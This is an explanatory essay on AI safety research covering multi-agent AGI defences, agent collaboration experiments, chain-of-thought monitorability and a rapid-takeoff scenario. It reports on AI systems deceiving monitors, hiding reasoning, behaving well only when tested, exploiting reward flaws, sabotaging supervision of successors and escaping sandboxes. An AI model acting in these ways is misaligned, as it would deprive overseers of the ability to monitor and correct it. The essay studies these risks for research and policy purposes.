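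If four independent layers of defence each fail 10 per cent of the time, all four will fail together 0.01 per cent of the time, or once in 10,000 events. A shared weakness with a 2 per cent chance of defeating all four raises this to 2.01 per cent, or about once in 50. Adding a fifth layer with the same weakness would reduce it only to 2.00 per cent, while adding one that also failed 10 per cent of the time but did not share the weakness would reduce it to 0.2 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones yet because many of the proposed defences do not exist.

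Some of the proposal's protections share weaknesses. Tomašev and colleagues consider it an advantage that cooperating agents may be copies of one model, since copies are less likely to work against each other. But if the monitors and AI judges also run on that model, a message that deceives an agent may also deceive the systems meant to catch it. Deposits, reputations, monitoring and legal liability all depend on the same register of identities, so one convincing forgery could undermine all of them. The most serious weakness may be that most of the protections cover only agents inside the market. A patchwork could form on the open internet, where there is no entry test or circuit breaker.

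Planners would therefore gain more by making the layers different than by adding more. They could, for instance, run the monitors on another developer's model or keep a second register under separate control.

### Teams of agents with one developer

Large teams of agents were already at work in 2026. In September Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reported that the system's function was still unknown. A scientist who had done doctoral research in Copenhagen called the finding essentially the same as unpublished work that a team there had shared with Claude, and suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. In December Google DeepMind announced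 a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (December 2026) credits the proof to a team of agents that used an internal version of Gemini 4 and were guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

A Chinese system called Qiushi Engine made progress on the kissing-number problem, which is to find the largest number of spheres that can touch a central one of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions the answer is 12, but for most higher dimensions mathematicians know only upper and lower limits. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system's agents set records in 19 dimensions. They beat the previous record by one sphere in dimensions 25 and 27, and by 8,736 in dimension 43.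 Several of the records build on arrangements that other people had published.

A single developer ran each of these teams and could test it as a whole, record what every agent did and shut it down. Tomašev and colleagues worry less about deliberate designs like these, because the developer can build in safeguards. Such teams also do not necessarily combine different skills. Genewein and colleagues note that the specialists in today's groups are often the same general model with different instructions, and that much of the gain comes from many copies working at once.

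### Experiments with strangers' agents

The best evidence for a patchwork comes from EinsteinArena, a website where anyone's agent can work on open mathematical problems. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild for New Discoveries* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes how the site gives each problem a public program that scores any solution, a ranking of the best solutions so far, and a forum where agents discuss methods and failed attempts. The site opened on 19 March 2026, and by May its agents had beaten the previous record on 11 of 15 problems.

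One problem was the kissing number in 11 dimensions, where the record was 593. Agents submitted arrangements of 594 spheres and tried to reduce the total overlap to zero. For a long time they made small improvements to an arrangement with an overlap score of about 0.156. Then one participant's agent found a quite different arrangement that scored 0.0119, and several others refined it. An agent called KawaiiCorgi replaced the score with a smoother function that was easier to minimise. It found that the values describing the spheres' relative positions were almost whole numbers, and rounded them to get an exact solution.

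Bianchi and colleagues credit the platform with raising the record from 593 to 604, but strangers' agents added only the first of those 11 spheres. The researchers then had agents extend the result to 604. Wide collaboration is clearer in a problem about how a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. One agent doubled the resolution of the best earlier solution, four others improved the result, and one of those four then raised the resolution again, taking the record from 0.9610 to 0.9626.

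Agents with different owners did cooperate here, but under unusually good conditions. The scoring program let an agent use a stranger's solution without trusting the stranger. Few jobs come with such a program, and even this one needed repairs after launch, because checking the spheres required more precision than ordinary computer arithmetic provides. The problems were all mathematical, so the results are weak evidence about general ability. Bianchi and colleagues also compared the results with earlier records, not with what the same agents would have found working separately with the same amount of computing.

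The site also illustrates a drawback of the identity rules in the four-layer plan. An agent has to solve a small computing puzzle to register, which discourages spam, but its owner can stay anonymous. Bianchi and colleagues chose this design to encourage people to take part. Requiring a verified legal owner for every agent would have excluded some of them.

The best evidence against a spontaneous patchwork comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts its population at over two million agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counts only about 185,000 active agents in the first eight months, and notes continuing doubts about how many accounts are really agents. Li and colleagues posted three kinds of task there from accounts that looked like ordinary members, without steering the replies.

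| Task | Posts | Posts with no reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard questions from many fields | 2,158 | 98.4% | A correct comment on 0.19%; the discussion as a whole reached the answer on 0.14% |
| School arithmetic, with the facts split among several comments | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of the 12 attempts were correct |
| Continue a count from the last number | 50 | 70% | 6 of the 17 replies were correct |

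On the hard questions, GPT-5.2 alone answered 7.0 per cent correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone answered 15.7 per cent. Li and colleagues chose these models because many Moltbook agents ran on them. Most of the gap between the models alone and the Moltbook agents comes from questions that received no comments. Of the 35 questions that did receive comments, four had at least one correct comment and three had a discussion that was correct as a whole, while GPT-5.2 alone got five right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got seven. That sample is too small to support firm conclusions. To test whether the discussions contained useful reasoning, the researchers also removed comments that gave explicit answers and showed the rest to nine models. Three models did better with the discussion and five did worse.

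The arithmetic task suggests that the agents could combine information from strangers but seldom tried. They had no reason to, since nobody paid them or ranked their answers. The totals in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* work out to nearly five comments per post across Moltbook in its first eight months, so the test posts may have been especially easy to ignore. The experiment shows that a large population is not enough to produce collective ability, but it leaves open what the same agents would do in a market that paid for correct answers, the setting Tomašev and colleagues have in mind.

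### The case for one strong model

A patchwork of AI services would matter less if a single strong model could outperform it, which Ngo expected to happen eventually. Many complex tasks do not divide neatly. While writing about Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and constantly revise it, and could not see how separate services would share that work. Systems that learn a whole task also tend to outperform systems built from parts that people specified. And if many services need the same mental abilities, it is more efficient to build those abilities once, in a system that can also learn new tasks quickly.

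The development of language models has since supported much of this argument. One model can now translate, write programs and analyse documents, which were largely separate services when Drexler wrote. Single models also have fewer gaps in ability for a patchwork of agents to fill. In December 2025 Tomašev and colleagues cited evidence that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. A year later the leading models often finish tasks that take a person a day or more.

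Specialists' price advantage may not last either. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed test score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 each year since 2023. A general model that is too expensive for routine work this year may be cheap enough next year. Specialists could remain slightly cheaper, but the savings might not justify the effort of finding and checking them.

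Differences in access are likely to last longer than differences in ability. A hospital's agent can read patient records and a bank's agent can move money, and a model doesn't gain either permission by being more intelligent. A group of agents that rely on each other for access could therefore persist even if they all ran on the same strong model. Testing that model would then reveal much more of what the group could do than testing weak specialists would, provided testers gave it the tools and permissions it could get from other agents.

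Ngo also disagrees with Tomašev and colleagues about where safety researchers should concentrate. Ngo thought a superintelligence made of services was much less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified one, and preferred, with some hesitation, to work on the larger risk. For example, cutting a 50 per cent risk by a tenth removes more risk (5 percentage points) than cutting a 5 per cent risk by nine-tenths (4.5 points). Tomašev and colleagues in effect reply that researchers don't have to choose so sharply between the two, because several separate AGIs would also trade, compete and collude, and people would need ways to govern them.

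## A successor to language models and the safety research that carries over

The agents in a patchwork would probably still be language models, which researchers have spent years learning to study. They read the models' reasoning, look for structure inside the networks and train models on human judgements. If the first dangerous AI worked differently, some of that effort would be wasted. How much would depend on what each method requires of the AI.

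### What each method needs

| The method needs | Examples | An AI on which it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written in words | Reading a model's working for signs that it plans to misbehave | One that reasons in numbers nobody can interpret |
| A network that learns from data | Training on human preferences; working out what parts of a network represent | One whose abilities come mostly from explicit rules or search |
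| A program running on a computer | Limiting its access, logging its actions, testing its behaviour, shutting it down | None because of form alone, though a capable enough AI might get around them |

Some AIs would not fit neatly into any one row. For example, an AI might learn mainly by adding to a store of memories while its parameters stayed fixed. Training that adjusts parameters would still work on it, but would leave the stored memories unchanged.

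How well the methods in the last row work depends more on the AI's capability than on its form. A sandbox, a sealed environment for running untrusted programs, works the same way whether the program is a language model or something else, but it stops working when the program can find a security flaw in it.

### The case that most of it carries over

Some safety researchers argued in 2026 that most work on language models would still reduce the risk from a different kind of AI. They assumed that the successor would be at least as capable as present models but not vastly superhuman, and that developers could train it to do particular things.

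Tests of behaviour carry over most easily, because testers don't need to know how an AI works to run them. They can give it a mock company network and record whether it breaks in. They can also reuse the software that runs thousands of these tests.

Researchers can reuse safety experiments on a successor to language models even if the original results don't apply to it. In one exercise, researchers train a model to pursue a hidden aim, and other teams try to discover it. In another, they let a model exploit loopholes in its training tasks and watch whether it then misbehaves elsewhere. Both need only an AI that people can train. Researchers who already know which experiments are informative could repeat them on a successor within weeks or months, with AI assistants rewriting the code.

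*Interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a network, is less certain to carry over. In one common technique, researchers split a network's activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once, and work out what each represents from the inputs that activate it. This might work on a successor because no general AI needs all its knowledge for any one task. Different networks that learn about the same world may also represent it in similar ways, which would let researchers translate an unfamiliar network's activity into concepts they know from language models. That similarity is still a hypothesis, and if it is wrong, researchers would have to identify many of the components from scratch.

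Language models could also help supervise their successors, much as Shah and colleagues plan to have AI help oversee AI. But a language model with aims of its own might sabotage this supervision, and even a trustworthy one would help developers build the successor sooner.

The researchers who make this case concede that work on readable reasoning would transfer badly. They also concede that a successor might generalise differently from its training, which is a more serious problem because it affects every test of behaviour. For example, a questionnaire that reliably identifies language models that flatter users might predict nothing about the new system, or the new system might be better at recognising tests and behaving well during them. Researchers could still use their existing tests, but they would have to recalibrate them.

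### The case that almost nothing does

*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, an online essay from December 2023, takes the opposite view. It argues that people make long plans, deceive each other and fight bitter wars over small differences in values, and that the fear of AI takeover is a fear of more capable systems that do the same. It concludes that if studies find no hidden planning in language models, then language models are not that kind of system, and the studies provide little evidence about AI that is.

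The essay also argues that language models are safe because their abilities are limited. Its author thought that developers could make them a thousand times larger without danger, but that such models would never make great discoveries or found new fields by themselves. Companies want AI that can, so they would look for whatever was missing, and adding it would remove the reason the old models were safe. The author particularly worried that a developer would make a small change to a network's design and go on believing that "LLMs are safe" after the change had made this false.

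The prediction about discoveries has not held up well. A team of language-model agents has since proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, though with a mathematician's guidance. The prediction about safety looks doubtful too. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, refers to recent incidents in which AI agents did not behave as intended, including one during the institute's own testing.

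The author could answer that today's reasoning models and agents are no longer the language models of 2023. That would support the warning about small changes but undermine the title, because research on the older models turned out to be relevant to the newer ones. Developers kept using preference training and tests of behaviour throughout the change.

A later reviewer of the essay agreed that we can't infer anything about two systems from the shared label "AI", but thought the essay overstated its case. The reviewer argued that people's writing records decisions made in pursuit of goals, so a network that learns to predict it might acquire goals of its own. The reviewer's better reason for caution was that theories predicting catastrophe concern AI with a complex goal, in situations that nobody can simulate well and where one mistake could be disastrous. No AI was yet working under those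 conditions, so the pessimistic theories also predicted roughly the good behaviour that people were seeing, and that behaviour wasn't evidence for either side.

The essay's argument is therefore much stronger against reassuring results than against research in general. If a language model learns to deceive its trainers, training a network can produce deception, and builders of any other network have reason to check for it. A finding that a language model does not deceive anyone applies only to that model.

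### Two methods from 2017

Safety research has already been through one change in the expected form of AI. Before language models became dominant, many safety researchers expected advanced AI to be an opaque agent trained by trial and error, much like the game-playing programs of the time. They designed their methods for such agents, and some of those methods are still used.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train agents on goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down as a score. A person watched two video clips of an agent, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. A second network learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a reward r, with

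P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If clip A's reward is 1 higher than the other clip's, the formula gives a 73 per cent chance that the person prefers A. The agent then trained to maximize predicted reward while the person kept comparing new clips.

Agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as agents trained with the true score. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the game's own score, but in Q*bert the agent never got past the first level. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which no score existed, from about 900 comparisons that a person made in less than an hour.

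Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 first learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A reward network learned from the rankings with the same formula, and the language model learned to produce answers that the network scored highly. People preferred the resulting model to GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time when both had 175 billion parameters. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3, and the method soon became standard.

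Researchers carried over their knowledge of how the method fails along with the method itself. When Christiano and colleagues stopped updating the reward network during training on Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The agents exploited a flaw in the predicted reward. Ouyang and colleagues guarded against the same problem by penalising the language model for moving too far from its starting behaviour.

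Another method from 2017 fared worse. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues set out to prove mathematically that a network would never break a given rule. They studied 45 small networks designed to warn aircraft of collisions. Each had five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and 300 internal units that could each be on or off. That allows up to 2^300 combinations (about 2 × 10^90), but their program could rule out most of them without checking each one. It proved, for example, that one of a network's output scores stayed below a fixed limit whenever the other aircraft was distant and much slower.

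Later programs can verify larger networks, but verification also requires a rule that can be stated mathematically. An engineer can write a rule about distance and speed as an inequality, but nobody knows how to do that for "never help anyone build a weapon" using the inputs and outputs of a language model. Preference learning required only that a person could compare two pieces of behaviour and that developers could train the system on a score.

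Two examples chosen with hindsight can't show what share of research will still apply after the next change. Both the game-playing agents and the language models were neural networks, so the success of preference learning is weak evidence about an AI that isn't a neural network. The comparison suggests asking how much any new safety method depends on particular features of the AI, such as being small or thinking in words.

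### Readable reasoning

Reading a model's reasoning requires more of this cooperation than any other common method does. A current language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes. If a problem takes more steps than that allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as people do in long division. People can follow this text, called the *chain of thought*, because the model learned to write from human text. A monitor, usually another AI, can therefore check it for a plan to misbehave before the model acts on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) called this a fragile opportunity and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

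A network that could do more steps internally would need to write out less of its reasoning. One that passed numbers to itself instead of words would leave no text to read, and one that had learned from video or its own trial and error might have no human language to reason in.

The opportunity to monitor models through their written reasoning is already shrinking, even without a change of paradigm. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models were poor at shaping their reasoning on request, which suggested that they would also be poor at disguising it. OpenAI was less reassuring by November, when *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* examined both this ability and the ability to solve problems without written reasoning. Better text prediction and some changes in network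 design improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over written reasoning. The researchers called their measures of both abilities imperfect but concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor.

Outsiders have reached similar conclusions. Safety researchers cited in Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) say that OpenAI's Astra appears to do less of its reasoning in visible text than earlier models did. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the British institute's tests of models before release, many of the properties that make AI agents easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

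Some of the loss may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning carries information about its final output. It improved monitoring on all three models they tested, which had been deliberately trained to make their reasoning harder to monitor. The technique requires an existing chain of thought, so it can't help with an AI that reasons without one.

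Developers have promised less than these findings might seem to call for. Korbak, Carroll and Baker, writing for OpenAI in March, referred to an "ongoing commitment" not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the chains of thought of its frontier models, and said that OpenAI would publish how well future models control their reasoning. The commitment rules out one way of damaging readable reasoning, but OpenAI could keep it and still release a model that writes down very little of its reasoning. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) makes looser recommendations for the industry. It advises developers to publish tests of monitorability and, "all else equal", to avoid training models to make their reasoning look nice. Constantin explains that a European code of practice has developers report on monitorability to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI's chief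 scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in September that the company was discussing "potential concrete standards" with outside organisations, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). None of these measures requires developers to give up a more capable model because nobody can read its reasoning.

### How soon a successor might arrive

People who doubt that language models can become AGI often conclude that AGI is far away. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) disputes this using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. Alexander estimates a 25 per cent chance of another advance as big as language models within three years, and a 25 per cent chance of one as big as deep learning within five.

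Alexander doesn't give a formula, but a standard version of the rule produces these figures. Suppose an era has lasted T years so far and will last L years in all, and that the present is equally likely to be any moment in it. The fraction already over, T/L, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The era ends within the next t years if L is less than T + t, which means that the fraction is more than T/(T + t). The chance of that is

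1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

Setting this equal to one quarter gives t = T/3. The transformer, the network design behind language models, appeared in 2017, so in 2026 T was 9 and t was three years. The probability reaches 50 per cent after T years, or nine years, and 90 per cent after 9T, or 81 years.

Applying the formula to other dates in Alexander's history of the field gives very different answers.

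| Start of the era | Age in 2026 | 25% chance of ending within | Even chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years |
| Transformers, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 years | 16 months | 4 years |
| Long written reasoning, 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years |

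So the rule is of little use until somebody decides how different the successor must be, and most of the disagreement is about that. The rule also uses no information about AI except a date. Alexander thinks successors will come sooner than it implies, because the number of researchers is growing fast and AI is starting to help them. But the easiest ideas may already have been found.

Alexander also argues that companies have little reason to risk a new paradigm while scaling keeps improving language models, so they will probably switch only when those improvements stop. This fits poorly with the rule, because the age of the transformer would then hardly affect the date of the switch.

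A new method also takes time to become dangerous. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and most of that time was spent on scaling up. Alexander expects the next delay to be shorter because the data centres already exist, though Genewein and colleagues warn that current tools may not suit a new paradigm. The researcher Steven Byrnes expects an even more abrupt change, to a method that needs little computing. The rule does support the modest conclusion that being sure language models will never become AGI is no reason to be sure that AGI is decades away.

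### Attempts to build one

Several groups are already trying to build a successor to language models, though the designs that depart least are still language models. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, February 2025) describes one with 3.5 billion parameters. The model passes its internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly before writing each word, so it can think for longer without writing more. Interpretability and preference training still apply to such a model, but a monitor has less written reasoning to read.

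Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has long argued that predicting text will not lead to human-level AI. While he was at Meta, the company released a *world model*, a network that learns to predict what will happen in its surroundings. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, June 2025) describes its training on more than a million hours of video, followed by less than 62 hours of recordings from robots. Given a picture of the desired result, the model could plan a robot arm's movements in a laboratory not included in its training data. LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to found a company that would build world models. A system like this has no chain of thought, but unlike a language model, it has a goal that people set explicitly and can inspect.

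David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, called for a larger break from language models in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025). They want agents to learn mainly from their own long experience of the world, and doubt that human language is the best medium for thought. Silver has since left to start a company, Ineffable Intelligence. Preference learning was designed for agents of roughly this kind. Tests before release would be less useful, because the goals of an agent that never stops learning could drift afterward.

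### Dividing a research budget

Let p be the chance that the first dangerous AI is a language model, v the value of a method if it is, and s the share of that value that survives if it isn't. The expected value of the method is

v × (p + (1 − p) × s)

Suppose p is 0.7, research on reading chains of thought loses all its value if language models are replaced, and research on restricting what an AI can reach keeps 90 per cent. The expected values are then 0.70v and 0.97v, so reading chains of thought is the better investment only if it is at least 1.4 times as useful on language models as restricting access is. If p is 0.5, it has to be 1.9 times as useful. These inputs are invented, but the example shows that it can make sense to spend a good deal on language models even with serious doubts about their future. The first grants in any field also tend to achieve more than later ones, which is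 a reason to fund several methods at once.

The formula leaves out timing. If chains of thought are going to become less readable, the best time to study them is now, and their most durable use is to check methods that don't need them. For example, researchers can compare what an interpretability tool finds inside a model with what the model writes about its plans. If the two agree in thousands of cases, researchers have some reason to trust the tool on a later model that doesn't write out its reasoning.

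Funders could also set money aside for repeating important experiments when a new kind of AI appears. This would cost much less if researchers had already published their code and kept it independent of any one design than if they had to start again under pressure. Similarly, after a major change to a product's network design, a developer could treat earlier safety results as invalid until someone has repeated the tests. Deciding which changes count as major would be hard, since the concern in the 2023 essay was a change that its makers considered minor.

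## A powerful system that needs little computing power

A successor to language models would be easier to govern if it also needed enormous data centres, because few companies could build it and governments would know where to look. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, expects it to need very little computing power. In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), he describes a small group that discovers a new way for machines to learn and takes it from obscurity to superintelligence within about two years. "Foom" is slang for such a rapid jump.

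### The argument from the brain

Byrnes starts from the undefended claim that language models will never become superintelligent, whatever training and tools developers add. His example of an ability they lack is founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help. People have done this, so some algorithm can do it, and he concludes that language models are the wrong algorithm.

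Byrnes takes the human brain as proof that a better learning algorithm exists. The cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers. Byrnes regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm, which starts out random and learns to see, speak and reason. Anyone who doubts this still has to explain how humans invented farming, science and rockets with one brain design, which is specified by a fairly small genome and hasn't changed much since our ancestors split from the chimpanzees'. His explanation is that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has found yet.

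This evidence is not enough to establish the scenario, which also depends on several further estimates. A small genome means that the instructions for building a brain are short, but short instructions can take a very long time to work out. We also can't tell from the brain alone how many chips would be needed to do what living tissue does.

| What Byrnes estimates | Figure | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
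| Computing to train a human-level AI | A thousandth of what language models used in 2022 | His view of which calculations the brain performs |
| Length of a training run | A couple of weeks | Learning from many experiences in parallel |
| Work between the first impressive result and superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years | The simple core, and the lack of any obvious bottleneck |
| Calendar time for that work | 0 to 2 years | Short training runs and little work |
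| Groups able to build one, once the method is known | Tens of thousands | The low cost of computing |
| Arrival of the method | Probably 5 to 25 years | A loose judgement that he says nobody should trust much |

The first figure is based on OpenAI's GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Byrnes thinks a single gaming chip could do the training in many months, but he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, a common data-centre chip that performs up to about 10^15 operations a second. At full capacity, ten H100s would perform 2 × 10^22 operations in two million seconds, or 23 days, so his first two estimates roughly agree.

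The estimate of 0 to 30 person-years is the most unusual. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario based on language models, allows millions of person-years for the same stretch. Byrnes argues that language models become useful quickly by imitating human text and then have trouble going beyond it, while a brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaGo Zero did at Go. Most of the work would therefore come before it could outperform language models at anything, and until then hardly anyone would notice it. After that, its developers could add artificial neurons, run it faster or pool what many copies had learned. If they got stuck, they could consult some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain.

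Byrnes does not need AI to improve itself for any of this. He uses a rough formula from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement = effort applied / difficulty of improving

People who expect language models to cause a sudden jump usually think improvement is hard and getting harder, but that AI researchers will increase the effort faster than the difficulty grows. Byrnes thinks improvement would be easy with the right method, so ordinary effort by a few people would be enough.

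### Why nobody has found it

One objection is that AI is worth so much money that someone would already have found a far better method if there were one. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies seldom leap forward because of an idea that people could have had years earlier. His counterexamples are wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a new shape of baseball bat and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. Only the last had stakes like those of AI, and it first required advances in physics. Byrnes replies that AI may also require an insight that no one has had yet.

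He also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. It supports his argument, because the prospect of fame and a million-dollar prize had not been enough to produce a proof. He does not expect language models to find the new method by themselves, and thinks they will help researchers only as search engines and programming tools do now.

The objection makes the scenario less likely but does not rule it out. Nobody can yet build a machine that learns as a brain does, so researchers have certainly missed something. But whatever they have missed could be hard to find, or need a lot of computing power to run, or both.

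A commenter under the post argued that because evolution proceeds by small changes that are each useful, the brain's algorithm probably combines many separate innovations, and an AI with only some of them should already be useful. Byrnes answered that such an AI would do nothing that language models can't, and would still count as unimpressive. Another commenter compared reproducing the algorithm to copying a modern steam engine piece by piece. Inventors improved the engine gradually, but the copy may not move until the last piece is in place.

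This shows that a gradual evolution can precede a sudden invention, but not that the hard pieces will all come early. The first commenter suggested that there might be 20 innovations, and that a few of them would produce an impressive AI with years of work left on the rest. Byrnes's argument doesn't rule that out.

### Whether large laboratories would get there first

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made the fullest case for a slower rise in a long comment under *Foom & Doom 1*. He argues that any new method will work poorly before it works well, and that large companies would run the early version on enormous clusters, perhaps combined with language models. He expects them to automate big parts of AI research this way more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

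Byrnes replied that adding imitation to a brain-like AI would hold it back. A person who automatically repeated whatever others said in a given situation would learn less than one who asked what they meant. Greenblatt answered that developers only have to find some way of using human data, whether or not brains use it that way. The original AlphaGo supports Greenblatt's point, because it imitated human games before it learned from its own. Byrnes compares language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and the new method to AlphaGo and its successors. But Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison implies language models will do a large share of human work before the new method overtakes them, which differs from the scenario Byrnes describes.

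They also disagree about what would slow developers down. Byrnes sees no bottleneck that would keep an AI that can already do impressive things from reaching superintelligence for hundreds of person-years of experiments. Greenblatt suggests inefficiency could, because the first versions might need 1,000 times the computing of a human lifetime to match top experts, and closing that gap would take time. Another comment in the discussion puts a lifetime's computing at roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP. A thousand times that is 3 × 10^26, which is above every threshold now in law, while Byrnes's figure is far below all of them. Regulators relying on these thresholds would therefore have advance warning of the first dangerous version only if it were inefficient.

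More computing power alone would probably not get a small group to superintelligence. Greenblatt measures skill in standard deviations (SD) above the median person, and estimates that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, gained 2 to 4 SD for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, going from a skilled player (2 SD) to a strongly superhuman one (7.5 SD) would take about 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI in general, Greenblatt expects only about 1.2 SD per tenfold increase when AI reaches the level of top humans. If that rate held throughout, the same gain would take 10^(5.5/1.2), or nearly 40,000 times as much. For training runs of the same length, a group that started with ten chips would need 300 to 3,000 in the first case and almost 400,000 in the second. To succeed with only a few chips, it would have to find better algorithms, as Byrnes expects it to.

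Greenblatt gave about a 3 per cent chance that a small team with the equivalent of fewer than 32 H100s would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group had built powerful AI. Byrnes allows up to two years for that transition, so the 3 per cent figure overstates their disagreement. Greenblatt also gave about a 10 per cent chance that someone would make a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress before AI could fully automate AI research, and thought safety researchers somewhat underrated this possibility.

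Greenblatt is confident partly because people who expected gradual progress predicted the enormous investment in AI, while people who expected a sudden jump did not. Greenblatt counts this as evidence of about two to one for gradual progress. Someone who gave the two views equal odds should then lower their probability of a sudden jump from 50 to 33 per cent, but someone who started at 90 per cent should lower it only to 82. Even these reductions may be too large if, as Byrnes believes, the money is going into the wrong kind of AI.

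Byrnes prefers not to argue publicly about why language models will fall short, because his reasons might help someone build the alternative. That may be responsible, but it means outsiders have to take his first premise largely on trust.

### New arguments in 2026

During the exchange, Byrnes asked what the many improvements in language-model algorithms had been. The answer matters because, if language models needed thousands of small improvements to become efficient, a new method would probably need years of refinement too. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes algorithmic progress as a fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, through better algorithms or data. By one of the group's estimates, this compute halves about every eight months, which would be a 4,000-fold fall over eight years.

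Byrnes disputed this in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026). He thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm since the transformer total less than tenfold. The transformer's advantage over older designs grows with scale, so a single invention can look like steady progress as models get bigger. He tested his account on nanochat, a small model that costs $73 to train and matches OpenAI's GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. He suggests that the 600-fold saving might be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning the software to the hardware and 8 from better data.

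Those factors are guesses that Byrnes chose to fit the total. He has never trained a language model, and he calls the whole comparison weak evidence. A reader commenting on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* objects that training a model to reason should count as a gain in efficiency, because it lets a small model match a much larger one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that many past improvements helped more at larger amounts of compute. If improvements to the next method did the same, the largest laboratories would gain the most from them, as Greenblatt expects.

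*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (June 2026) challenges the computing estimate more directly. It argues that a brain-like AI wouldn't necessarily need far less computing just because people need far less data than AI does to learn most things. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, but only after nearly two decades of learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. In a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, players finished a simple computer game in under two minutes, but took more than 20 when the researchers disguised its ladders, keys and monsters. Existing programs that learn from few examples usually use more computing to do so, for instance by practising in their own simulation of the world.

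The essay concludes that training an AGI would probably take at least 1,000 times the computing power of the best consumer chip, so controls on training compute will probably remain relevant. This is less certain for controls on use, because the finished AI might run on a single chip.

Byrnes replied that his estimate rests mainly on how much computing the brain does, and only a little on how few examples it needs to learn. He added that deafblind people are about as intelligent as anyone else, even though sight and hearing supply more than 99 per cent of the data most brains receive. The essay therefore removes an intuitive reason to believe his estimate, but it does not refute his main reason.

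Even the essay's minimum might fall below legal thresholds. A gaming chip that performs 2 × 10^14 operations a second would perform about 6 × 10^21 in a year. A thousand such chips would perform about 6 × 10^24, which is still below the European threshold. But a thousand chips running for a year are much harder to hide than ten running for a month.

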